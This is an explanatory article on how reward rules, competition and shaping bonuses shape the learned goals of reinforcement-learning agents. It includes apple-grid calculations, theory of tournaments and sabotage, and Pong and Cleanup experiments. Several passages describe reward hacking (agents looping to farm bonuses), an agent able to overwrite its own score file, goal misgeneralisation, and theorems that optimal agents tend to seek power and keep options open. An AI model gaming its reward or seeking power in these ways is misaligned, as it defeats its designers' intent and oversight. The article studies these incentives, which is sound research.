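# How reward and competition shape the goals of reinforcement-learning agents

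## Reward, competition and goals in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring larger rewards. The system's designers choose the rule that produces the reward. When several agents learn in the same environment, the designers also choose how one agent's success affects the others' rewards.

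Suppose two agents, A and B, move around a grid where apples grow. Before training, they act at random, and neither wants apples or has any attitude toward the other. The designers could write any of the following rules for when A picks an apple.

| Reward rule | A receives | B receives | What B is to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent scores its own apples | +1 | 0 | An obstacle, and a competitor if apples run short |
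| Both agents score every apple | +1 | +1 | A teammate |
| One agent's gain is the other's loss | +1 | −1 | A rival |

The grid, the apples and the possible moves are the same under all three scoring rules, but the effect of interfering with the other agent changes. When one agent's gain is the other's loss, A gains as much by keeping B from an apple as by picking one itself. Under the shared score, A loses a point by keeping B from an apple. When each agent scores its own apples, B's absence helps A only if B would have taken apples that A could have reached. How often that happens depends on how many apples grow, which the designers also set.

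### The training loop

At each time step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new observation. The agent chooses according to its policy, which is usually a neural network that takes in the observation and gives each available action a probability. One complete run, such as a game of chess or a thousand steps on the grid, is called an episode.

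An agent learns by changing its policy in response to rewards, which are numbers and don't imply that the agent feels pleasure or wants anything. One of the simplest methods keeps a preference for each action and makes the probability of an action proportional to *e* raised to its preference. After each action, the method adds α(R − R̄)(1 − π) to that action's preference, where R is the reward just received, R̄ is the average of earlier rewards, π is the probability of the action before the update, and α is a small step size. The preferences for the other actions move the opposite way. For example, an agent might have two equally likely actions, an average reward of 0 so far and α = 0.1. If it tries one action and receives a reward of 1, the preference for that action rises from 0 to 0.05, the other falls to −0.05, and the probability of repeating the action rises from 50% to about 52.5%.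 The policy settles after many thousands of such updates. Because each update compares the reward with the running average, adding 100 to every reward would have no lasting effect on learning.

Most useful actions pay off late, so training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Changing γ can change an agent's behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose an agent must choose between one apple that it can pick on the next step and two that it can pick only on the tenth, and each apple gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the two distant apples are worth 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.77, so the agent does better to take the near one, which is worth 1. With γ = 0.99, the distant apples are worth about 1.83, and the agent does better to go to them.

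Walking towards a tree earns nothing, so a learning method needs some way to credit the walk with the apple at the end of it. Many methods do this by estimating the value of each action in each situation, meaning the return that the agent can expect to follow. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, give the update for a well-known method of this type, Q-learning:

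Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the current situation, a the action, r the reward, s′ the next situation, and "max" selects the best action available there. Once the estimate for picking an apple has reached 1, the estimate for the step that brings the agent beside the tree moves towards γ, the one before it towards γ², and so on back along the path. In this way, value spreads to whatever reliably comes before reward, whether it is a step towards a tree or a shove that sends another agent away from it.

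### Several agents in one environment

The standard model for more than one learner is the Markov game. Du and colleagues define it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state given the current state and all agents' actions, a discount factor, and a separate reward function Rᵢ for each agent i. ("Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future.) According to the online text *Multi agent reinforcement learning*, each agent aims to maximise its own expected discounted reward, considering what all the others may do. In many such games, an agent sees only part of the state.

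These games are classified by how the agents' reward functions relate to each other. In a common-reward game, all the reward functions are identical, so every agent receives the same reward, called a team reward. In a zero-sum game, the rewards always add up to zero, so when there are two sides, one side's gain equals the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Designers can also blend an agent's own reward with its team's average in any proportion.

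The Prisoner's Dilemma is the classic mixed-motive case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one common version, each player receives a penalty of 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the cooperator receives a penalty of 5. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

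Level-based foraging is more similar to the apple grid. In this test environment, every agent and every apple has a numerical level. Agents can collect an apple only if they stand next to it and their combined levels are at least as high as the apple's. In one version, only the agents that help collect an apple receive a reward. Agents therefore compete to reach low-level apples first but need each other's help to collect high-level ones.

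Team reward removes that conflict but makes learning harder. Du and colleagues point out that a single shared number does not identify which agent's action earned it. Suppose three foragers try to collect an apple, and two succeed while the third is too weak to contribute. All three receive +1, so the update strengthens the third agent's useless action along with the useful ones. Contests between teams combine the types of reward, because each agent shares its team's interest and opposes the other team's.

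Other learners also make an agent's environment unstable. When one agent improves its policy, it changes what the others' actions lead to, so they have to adapt, which changes things for the first agent. Self-play makes use of this by training an agent against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from random play and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, with the result of each game as its only reward. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

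If reward arrives only at the end, a beginner may have nothing to learn from, since an agent that never wins always gets the same reward. Designers therefore often add a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps. A chess program might receive a little for each captured piece, but it might then find ways to capture pieces and lose the game. On the apple grid, suppose that each step towards a tree earns 0.1 and a step away carries no penalty. An agent that shuffles back and forth for a hundred steps collects about 5 points, as much as it would get from five apples. This is reward hacking, which means obtaining high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

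### Three meanings of "goal"

The shuffling agent has done well under the rule as written, but whether it has "pursued its goal" depends on which of three things "goal" refers to.

The specified objective is the reward function and reward-sharing rule that the designers wrote down. One can read it from the code without watching the agent. It may differ from what the designers intended. For example, if a maze-running agent receives +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, an agent that wanders for hours before escaping scores the same as one that leaves at once. A reward of −1 for each step in the maze would have given the agent a reason to escape quickly.

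An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it leads to reward. A textbook example is a robot that earns +1 for each empty can it collects and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Recharging earns 0. Suppose that a search on a low battery has an even chance of ending in a rescue and otherwise brings in two cans. The expected reward for that step is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, so recharging is the better choice. Calculations like this show which instrumental goals an objective favours. To check that a particular behaviour is instrumental, an experimenter can remove its connection with reward and train a new agent. If a robot trained with an inexhaustible battery still visits the charger, the visits have some other cause. Similarly, if an agent blocks its neighbour's path to the apples, an experimenter can make apples unlimited, retrain, and see whether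 the blocking stops.

The learned goal is what a trained agent competently steers towards, as shown by its choices in situations unlike training. It can differ from the specified objective because training adjusts a network's weights and does not copy the reward function into them. Designers usually freeze the weights once training ends, and the agent then goes on acting although reward no longer changes its policy. Training pushes the agent towards maximising reward, and textbooks often describe this as the agent's goal. For any particular trained network, that description is a hypothesis that has to be tested.

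A test of which goal an agent has learned must use situations in which the candidate goals lead to different actions. If every apple in training grew in the north-east corner, "go to the apples" and "go to the north-east" would earn the same reward, and the agent's behaviour in training would fit both. If the experimenter then moves the apples south and the agent walks straight to the empty corner, it has learned to go to the corner. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation even though the training reward was correct. An agent that blunders about instead shows only that its skills do not carry over. The ambiguity is general because one policy can be optimal for many different reward functions. In the extreme case, a function that gives the same reward for everything makes every policy optimal.

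### The edge of the agent, and what counts as a resource

The standard textbook on reinforcement learning treats anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. For a recycling robot, this includes its own battery, motors, joints and sensors, as well as all other agents. It also includes the computation of the reward, even if that runs on a chip in the robot's body. An agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still be unable to set it, just as a person can understand a Rubik's cube completely and fail to solve it. The rule exists because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could give itself any reward it liked would have no task left.

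The model assumes that the reward is outside the agent's control, but this assumption can fail on a real machine. A program with write access to the file that holds its score can change the score directly. Whether the reward is "outside the agent" then depends on how well the engineers have secured that file.

When the boundary between agent and environment is drawn this way, everything an agent could need for its task lies in the environment, such as apples, battery charge, open squares and other agents' help. A resource is anything an agent can use, hold or deny to others to raise its reward. Whether something is a resource depends on the reward rule. An apple is a resource to an agent rewarded for collecting apples, but not to one rewarded only for reaching the far wall. In level-based foraging, a high-level neighbour is a resource when an apple's level is too high for the agent to collect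 it alone.

Competing agents can also deny each other information. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) describes IC3Net, in which each agent has its own reward and a gate that sends its message either to all the other agents or to none. When the learning agents could also exchange messages with opponents, the opponents ended up not communicating, which the survey attributes to the risk of exploitation. This brief second-hand report is enough to illustrate denial but not to measure it.

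None of this assumes that an agent has a concept of ownership. If an agent guards a patch of apples but stops once apples no longer affect its reward, its behavior shows only that it treated the patch as a resource. Evidence for something like "mine" and "yours" would have to be different, such as an agent leaving alone what another had gathered even when taking it would increase its own reward.

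### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can establish which behaviour a reward rule favours in an agent that optimises it well, but a real training run may produce different behaviour or little learning at all. Controlled experiments that change only the reward, or only the supply of a resource such as apples, come closest to showing cause, though usually in small worlds. Large-scale self-play shows what competition can produce with enormous amounts of practice, but the runs are expensive and researchers seldom repeat them with one ingredient changed. To test which goal an agent has learned, researchers need to move the apples and see whether the agent still seeks them. Language models are harder to study because they have already been trained on a great deal of human writing about winning and losing. Researchers who train a model further for success can compare its behaviour before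 and after. If they only place it in a competition, they must also vary the incentives to separate their effect from the model's existing habits. Observing systems in use, such as pricing software, captures real stakes and rivals, but outsiders rarely know the specified objective, and without it they can hardly tell an instrumental goal from a learned one.

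## What theory predicts from the form of the reward

Once the designers have fixed a reward rule, we can calculate some of its consequences. On the apple grid, much depends on the weight that A's reward gives to B's apples.

### How much B's apples count for A

To blend each agent's own reward with its team's average, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this rule for agent *i*:

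rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Here ρᵢ is the agent's own reward, ρ̄ is the average reward over the whole team, including the agent, and τ is the team spirit. At τ = 0 each agent receives only its own reward, and at τ = 1 every agent receives the team average.

A rivalrous rule subtracts part of what the opponent earns:

r = own reward − λ × rival's reward

With two agents, the rewards add up to (1 − λ) times the total harvest. If λ is below 1, a bigger harvest can leave both agents better off. At λ = 1, the game is zero-sum. In the Dota 2 project, Berner and colleagues subtracted the average of the enemies' rewards from each agent's reward, which is the λ = 1 rule applied between teams.

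Suppose that A and B gather 5 apples each if they leave each other alone. If A instead disables B early in the episode, A gets 8 apples and B gets 1, so the total falls from 10 to 9. Under the sharing rule, the team average after the attack is 4.5, so A receives 8(1 − τ) + 4.5τ = 8 − 3.5τ. Without the attack, A receives 5, whatever τ is. A therefore gains from attacking whenever τ is below 6/7, or about 0.86. Even at τ = 0.5, A receives 6.25 if it attacks and 5 if it doesn't.

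If attacking also reduces A's own apples, leaving A with 4 and B with 1, an agent rewarded only for its own apples will not attack, because it would have 5 if it did not. Under the rivalrous rule, A receives 4 − λ if it attacks and 5 − 5λ if it does not, so attacking gives A more reward when λ exceeds 1/4.

| Rule for A's reward | No attack (A 5, B 5) | Gainful attack (A 8, B 1) | Costly attack (A 4, B 1) |
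|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing, τ = 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Half sharing, τ = 0.5 | 5 | 6.25 | 3.25 |
| Own apples only | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Rivalrous, λ = 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Rivalrous, λ = 1 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, so either rule can be written as A's apples plus *w* times B's apples. The weight *w* is −λ under the rivalrous rule and τ/(2 − τ) under sharing between two agents. An action raises A's reward when A's change in apples plus *w* times B's change is above zero. For the gainful attack, this sum is 3 − 4*w*, which is positive if *w* is below 3/4, or equivalently, under sharing, if τ is below 6/7. For the costly attack, it is −1 − 4*w*, which is positive only if *w* is below −1/4.

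The weight *w* measures how much an apple collected by B counts toward A's reward, compared with one A collects. At *w* = 1, A's reward is the same whichever agent collects the apple. The apple grid's other two scoring rules reward each agent only for its own apples (*w* = 0) or make one agent's gain the other's loss (*w* = −1).

This gives A two different reasons to attack. If A scores only its own apples, disabling B is an instrumental goal, and the only benefit is the apples that B leaves behind. With enough apples for both, A would get 5 either way and gain nothing from the shove. Under the rivalrous rule, B's loss is part of the specified objective, so an attack can raise A's reward even when apples are unlimited. Scarcity should therefore affect a self-scoring agent's decision to attack much more than a rivalrous agent's.

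Under full sharing (τ = 1), A's reward depends on the total harvest, so B is safe only while disabling it would lower that total. If B were so clumsy that putting it in the ditch left A with 10 apples and B with 1, the average would rise from 5 to 5.5 and A would attack at every value of τ.

Team size also matters, because each teammate's share of the average shrinks as the team grows. With five agents, if the gainful attack affects only A and B, it benefits A up to τ = 15/16. Now suppose two teams of two compete, and A can make one enemy lose an apple by a manoeuvre that makes A's own teammate lose three. The enemies' average falls by 0.5, which A gains if λ = 1, and A's share of its teammate's loss is 1.5τ. A therefore sacrifices its teammate's apples whenever τ is below 1/3.

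All these calculations treat B as a fixed part of the environment. If B can hit back, or learns to avoid ditches, the numbers of apples change and we have to look for an equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy.

### Pay by rank

Many competitions reward the order of finish and ignore the margin. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, worked out what this does to effort. Two workers each choose how much skill μ to acquire, at a cost C(μ), and each one's output is μ plus luck. Whoever produces more receives a prize W₁ and the other receives W₂. In equilibrium, both workers choose the level at which

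C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0)

The left side is the marginal cost of skill. On the right, g(0) is the probability density of a tie, which measures how likely a little more output is to turn a loss into a win. Effort depends only on the gap between the prizes, while their general level determines whether anyone enters. The two workers end up equally skilled, so the winner is determined by luck. This equilibrium may not exist if luck has too little effect on the outcome.

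For workers who do not mind risk, Lazear and Rosen found that tournaments are as efficient as piece rates, which pay a fixed amount per unit of output. A contest against a fixed standard can do equally well. The equivalence assumes that workers can raise their own output but cannot lower a rival's. Winning depends on the difference between two outputs, so lowering the rival's output by one unit improves a worker's chance of winning as much as producing one more unit, which means that *w* is −1 in the terms used above.

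Suppose the agent with more apples receives a reward of 1, the other receives 0, and a coin toss settles ties. If both gather 5 apples, A's expected reward is 0.5. If A gives up one apple to attack B, A ends with 4 apples and B with 1, so A receives 1. A therefore attacks, and would do so even if the attack left it with only 2 apples. If A instead received 1 for ending with at least 5 apples, however many B has, it would leave B alone, because attacking would leave it with fewer than 5.

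Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, drew the consequence for firms: when pay depends on comparisons between workers, compressing it reduces uncooperative behaviour, and some compression is efficient. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, put sabotage and effort into one formula. A contestant's expected payoff is

π = w₂ + p(e, s) Δw − c(e, s)

where w₂ is the loser's prize, Δw the gap between the prizes, p the probability of winning, *e* the contestants' efforts and *s* their acts of sabotage, and c is the contestant's own cost. The best amount of sabotage is the point where a little more of it would cost as much as it adds to p × Δw. Narrowing the gap therefore reduces sabotage, at least under the usual assumptions about costs. It also reduces honest effort, for the same reason. As Stewart (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Pay Equality*, summarises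 Lazear's model, a flat salary would end sabotage and productive work together, so the firm settles for a smaller winning prize than it would offer if sabotage were impossible.

With three or more contestants, the theory also predicts whom they will attack. If A believes C will beat everyone else, harming B does not improve A's chance of first place, so A should direct any sabotage at C. Chowdhury and Gürtler review models in which strong players hold back in early rounds to avoid becoming the target, or stay out of the contest. When teams compete and each member's contribution depends on the others', the best target may be the weakest member of the other team.

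There is some evidence that people behave this way. When Spanish football raised the reward for a win from two league points to three, teams fielded more attackers and more defenders and committed more fouls. Australian employees reported helping each other less when their pay depended on relative performance. But Chowdhury and Gürtler note that hardly anyone records sabotage outside sport, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories. They also describe an experiment in which people paid a flat wage sabotaged each other once they could see how they ranked. People evidently bring some rivalry to a contest that doesn't come from the pay. The model leaves this rivalry out, and an agent trained from scratch has no earlier experience that could have produced it.

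Whether harming a rival counts as a fault depends on the designers' purpose. A firm wants output, which sabotage reduces. In chess, players are supposed to win by taking the opponent's pieces, so a designer who rewards only victory gets the intended behaviour. Problems arise when the environment lets agents harm rivals in ways the designers never meant to reward.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

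A shaping reward is also a change to the reward rule, and it can go badly wrong, as it did with the shuffling agent that collected 5 points without picking an apple. Randløv and Alstrøm saw a similar failure in 1998 when they rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus over and over.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays for each step from state s to state s′ the bonus

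F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. A bonus of this form never changes which policies are optimal. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero. If the run ends, the designer must set the final state's potential to zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so the agent's actions can't change it.

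Setting the potential to −0.1 times the distance to the tree fixes the shuffling agent. Without discounting, a step towards the tree now earns 0.1 and a step away loses 0.1, so shuffling earns nothing. With γ = 0.99 and a start ten steps from the tree, an agent that walks straight there collects bonuses with a discounted total of 1. An agent that stands still for ever receives 0.01 per step, which also totals 1 after discounting. The bonus therefore doesn't affect the choice between walking and standing, which depends only on the apple. But the walker receives about 0.1 at each step, long before it reaches the apple, and this early signal speeds up learning.

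Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form makes a worse policy look best in some environments. Such a bonus may be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to know how that environment works to be sure.

The result also holds for several agents, with Nash equilibria in place of optimal policies. Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that such bonuses leave the equilibria of the underlying game unchanged, and Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) proved the same for games in which the players' interests may partly agree. As with a single agent, the bonuses shift each agent's total reward by a constant, whatever it and the others do, so its best reply to them stays the same.

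A game can have several equilibria, and reward shaping may change which one the agents reach. Suppose two weak foragers can lift a large apple together or pick small ones separately. Going to the large apple is pointless unless the other forager comes too, so both arrangements can be equilibria. A bonus for approaching the large apple creates no new equilibrium, but it may well bring both agents there at the same time often enough for them to learn to cooperate.

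The sharing and rivalrous rules have no such guarantee. A penalty of λ for each apple that B picks does not cancel along the path, and it can change the best policy, as in the costly attack. Practical bonuses often lack the guarantee too. Berner and colleagues based their bonuses only loosely on potentials and state that the guarantees do not apply. For example, their agents earned a reward for each unit of gold they gained and kept that reward when they later spent or lost the gold.

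### When a designer does better to reward something else

Potential-based shaping does not change which policy would be best for an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) asked what reward to give an agent whose abilities are limited, and they treated that reward as distinct from the designer's aim.

They start with an agent that learns in a particular way and the designer's measure of its success, which they call fitness. They define the optimal reward function as the one that leads to the highest lifetime fitness when the agent learns from it in the environments it may face. This function need not be fitness itself. The terms come from evolution, where natural selection favours offspring but animals find food or warmth rewarding. In their computer experiments, an automated search found reward functions that differed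 from fitness and produced fitter agents than a reward based on fitness alone.

The earlier discounting example shows how this can happen. With γ = 0.9, the agent took one nearby apple over two distant ones, which together were worth only about 0.77 to it after discounting. A designer who values all apples equally would prefer the two. If the designer cannot change γ, raising the reward for each distant apple to 1.5 makes the pair worth about 1.16, and the agent walks to the far tree. The designer gets more apples by using a reward that differs from their own values.

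If an agent optimised perfectly over the designer's own horizon, no other reward could do better than the designer's own measure of success, so the case for using a different one depends on the agent's limits. One therefore cannot infer the designers' aim from the reward. OpenAI Five's designers, for instance, wanted teammates to share rewards fully in the end but began training with a lower "team spirit" setting. A substitute reward also creates incentives of its own. A designer who wants a large harvest might offer a prize for the most apples to spur on slow learners, but the prize would also reward agents for shoving rivals.

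### Which things are resources

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) offer a way to tell whether a particular thing is a resource. They observe that a goal and an environment together create secondary objectives, or incentives, and they find these by drawing a diagram. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, nodes for the things that may vary, and a node for the reward, with arrows showing causal influence.

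Under their early definition, an agent had an incentive to control a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable however it liked. On the apple grid, rain would qualify because more rain means more apples, even though A cannot make it rain. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), a later version of this work, criticizes the definition for including events that the agent cannot bring about, and so overstating what shapes its policy.

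The corrected concept is the instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt and others, 2021). An agent has this incentive on a variable X if some alternative to its best decision would change expected reward when the change in decision can affect only X and whatever follows from X. This is possible only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision to X and from X to the reward.

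If A is rewarded for its own apples and apples are scarce, arrows run from A's shove to B's condition, from there to the apples left on the trees, and from those to A's reward. A then has an incentive to control B's ability to move. If apples are unlimited, this path breaks because B's condition no longer affects what A can gather. The rivalrous rule adds a second path, from B's condition to B's apples to A's reward, which remains even when apples are unlimited. The sharing rule adds the same path with the opposite sign. B is therefore useful to A as a helper under the sharing rule, while A gains from disabling B under the rivalrous rule. The path alone does not determine the sign or size of the incentive, so finding them requires numbers like those in the table.

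Drawing the right arrows requires knowledge of causes, not just correlations. *Agent Incentives* gives pairs of diagrams that assign the same probabilities to everything under every policy but imply different incentives. Suppose that on the grid, more apples survive whenever A shoves B. This could be because B would have eaten them, or because the noise of the shove scares off birds and B's fall is a side effect. If the fall and the noise always occur together, the records look identical in both cases, but A has an incentive to disable B only in the first. To find out which case is true, an experimenter would have to block one possible cause while leaving the other in place, for example by removing the birds or by letting B climb straight out of the ditch.

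### Keeping options open

The results so far assume a known reward. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), studied the case where the reward is unknown and found that in many environments most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open.

Suppose that A stands at a fork. If it goes left, B will disable it and it will stay there permanently. If it goes right, it can settle beside any one of three trees. The reward for each of these four final places is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and only long-run reward matters. Each place is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that A does best by going right is three in four. The rewards were not chosen to penalize being disabled, but going left rules out the three other places, one of which is usually the best.

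Their measure of power is how well an optimal agent could do from a given state, averaged over the possible reward functions. In this example it is 1/2 on the left and 3/4 on the right. The general theorem replaces the random draw with a symmetry. If states can be relabelled so that everything reachable through one action matches part of what is reachable through another, then the action with more options is more likely to be optimal in most cases. "Most" means that, among all the versions of any probability distribution over reward functions that relabelling produces, at least as many make the wider action more likely to be optimal as make the narrower one more likely.

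The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent sees all of them, the reward depends on the state, the policy is optimal, and the symmetry holds. The version about final places, as in the fork example, also assumes that the agent optimizes almost entirely for long-run reward. There is only one learner, so B may push A over, but only as a fixed part of the environment.

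Even then, the action that leads to more power is not always more likely to be optimal. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* includes a small example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is less likely to be optimal. This can happen because reaching a well-connected state may take extra steps. Such cases mean that the main theorem is not true merely by definition.

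A more serious objection is that designers choose a reward function rather than drawing one at random. If the one they choose rewards A for lying still in the ditch, the optimal policy goes left, and counting the other functions they might have chosen does not help predict what this agent will do. The count is relevant when nobody knows which goal an agent has learned, but relying on it then requires assuming that training does not pick out the exceptions, and the theorem gives no reason to believe that.

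The result also assumes that rewards depend on where the agent ends up. If rewards were instead assigned at random to exact sequences of attempted moves, neither branch of the fork would have an advantage, because an agent in the ditch can attempt as many different sequences as an agent among the trees, even if none of them gets it anywhere. The assumption is reasonable for most tasks people set, but it has to be defended as an assumption about those tasks.

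"Power" is also a strong word for this quantity, which measures access to options, not dominance over anyone. A has a reason to interfere with B only if B can take away A's options or holds some that A could use. When the reward is known, as in the apple example, it is better to calculate the value of the attack directly.

### Optimal policies and trained ones

All these results describe agents that have found the best policy or groups that have reached an equilibrium, but training may not lead to either. At τ = 0.5 the gainful attack is worth 6.25 compared with 5, but an agent cannot learn this without trying it. If disabling B takes four particular moves in a row and there are five possible moves at each step, an agent acting at random completes the sequence about once in 625 attempts. Half-finished attacks take time that the agent could have spent on apples, so early updates may push it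 away from the policy that would earn the most reward.

Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the results on power to policies whose return is within a margin ε of the best possible. A difference in power between two states still holds for these policies if it is large compared with ε. An agent that has never discovered the ditch may fall short of the best return by much more than ε.

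Agents that learn together may also never settle on stable strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, but two agents that keep adjusting to each other's recent moves can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. When there are several equilibria, as with the two foragers and the large apple, the theory identifies the possible outcomes but often cannot predict which one a given training run will reach. Some researchers also argue that trained agents do not aim at reward.

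So if an experimenter trains A at τ = 0.5 and sees no attacks, there are at least two explanations. The attack may be worth less in the actual grid than the calculation assumed, or training may have stopped short of the best policy. One way to tell them apart is to take a policy that already attacks and continue training it with the same reward. If the attacks persist and A's reward stays above 5, the attack was profitable and the original agent had not learned it.

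## Experiments that change the reward and keep the game

Researchers can test whether trained agents behave as the calculations predict by training them in one game with one learning algorithm and changing only the payoffs. If behaviour differs more between payoff rules than between repeated runs under the same rule, the payoffs caused the difference.

### Pong under nine payoff rules

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down one side of the screen and try to hit a ball past each other. In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues trained two agents to play it from raw screen images. Each agent was a separate Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the action values used in Q-learning, and learned only from its own reward.

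The agent that missed the ball always received −1. The agent that scored received ρ, which the experimenters set to nine values from +1 to −1. At ρ = 1, the game is ordinary zero-sum Pong. At ρ = −1, both agents lose a point whenever the ball leaves play, so they share the same reward. The agents trained for 12.5 million time steps under each rule, then played ten test games.

| Reward for scoring (ρ) | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
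|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Under the zero-sum rule, the agents hit the ball about seven times per point and often angled it off the walls. Under the team reward, rallies averaged 655 hits and the ball almost never touched a wall. In some rallies, both paddles settled at the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across. The agents made occasional random moves even in test games, but at the edge such a move can shift a paddle in only one direction. Other rallies never reached this arrangement, so rally lengths varied widely (±543 hits).

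Behaviour changed unevenly between the two extremes. Rallies were shortest at ρ = 0, where an agent loses a point for its own misses and neither gains nor loses from the other's, much like an agent rewarded only for its own apples. The largest change came between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Tampuu and colleagues give the spread across repeated test games but do not report training several pairs under each rule, so the high count of wall bounces at ρ = 0.25 could be peculiar to one pair.

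The last column shows a side effect of the cooperative rule. After a point, the ball stays out of play until the agent that scored chooses the "fire" action. When ρ is zero or less, no event in the game gives a positive reward, so an agent can get the best possible total, zero, by never serving. In the test games, 1% of actions were random, and a random action had a one-in-four chance of being "fire", so an agent that never chose to serve would still do so by accident about once in 400 frames. The agents with ρ at or below zero waited about that long or longer, which fits this explanation.

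Under the team reward, the agents therefore learned to keep the ball in play once it was moving and to avoid serving. The experimenters wanted long rallies, but their rule penalised only lost balls. A small reward for each return would have given the agents a reason to serve.

The competitive agents' readiness to serve is harder to explain. Two equally good players receive (ρ − 1)/2 per point on average, which is zero at ρ = 1 and −0.25 at ρ = 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, an agent would have to win more than two-thirds of the points to average a positive reward, yet these agents served after about 148 frames. They may have overestimated their future reward. Tampuu and colleagues found that both zero-sum agents expected a reward of about 0.5 in most positions, although two equal players should expect about zero. Q-learning is known to produce such overestimates.

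### Guilt and envy as reward terms

Unlike Pong, the games Cleanup and Harvest have a shared resource that players can use up or maintain. Five agents each receive a reward of 1 for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Agents in both games can also fire a beam that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

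Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, changed the reward in these games by adding two penalties for inequality. Agent *i* learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where N is the number of agents, the sums run over all the others, and *e* is a running total of an agent's recent rewards in which older ones count for less. The running total is necessary because agents rarely eat apples at the same moment. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, and the researchers loosely call it envy. The β term, which they call guilt, penalises it for having more. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

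Suppose A's running total is 5 and B's is 1. A guilty A loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 at that step, and an envious B loses 5 × 4 = 20. If B gives up 1 unit of reward to fine A, A falls far behind and B's penalty disappears. The earlier weight *w*, which is the value to an agent of another's apple relative to one of its own, is −α/(1 + α) for an envious agent that is behind, or −5/6 here. Envy therefore makes a trailing agent's reward strongly rivalrous, so the agent will give up some of its own reward to harm whoever is ahead.

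In Harvest, that rivalry helped the group. Agents rewarded only for their own apples stripped the orchard, but one envious agent among five made the harvest sustainable by fining those who took too much, though the fines themselves took away much of the gain. Guilt helped only slightly. In Cleanup, by contrast, groups of five guilty agents reached a large collective reward, with two of them regularly clearing waste. Envy did not help there, because fining an agent does not teach it to clean. Guilt also had to be common in the group, because selfish agents could exploit the guilty ones.

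When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequality penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the penalties worked partly like a shaping reward, by giving agents an immediate signal about harm that would otherwise show up much later.

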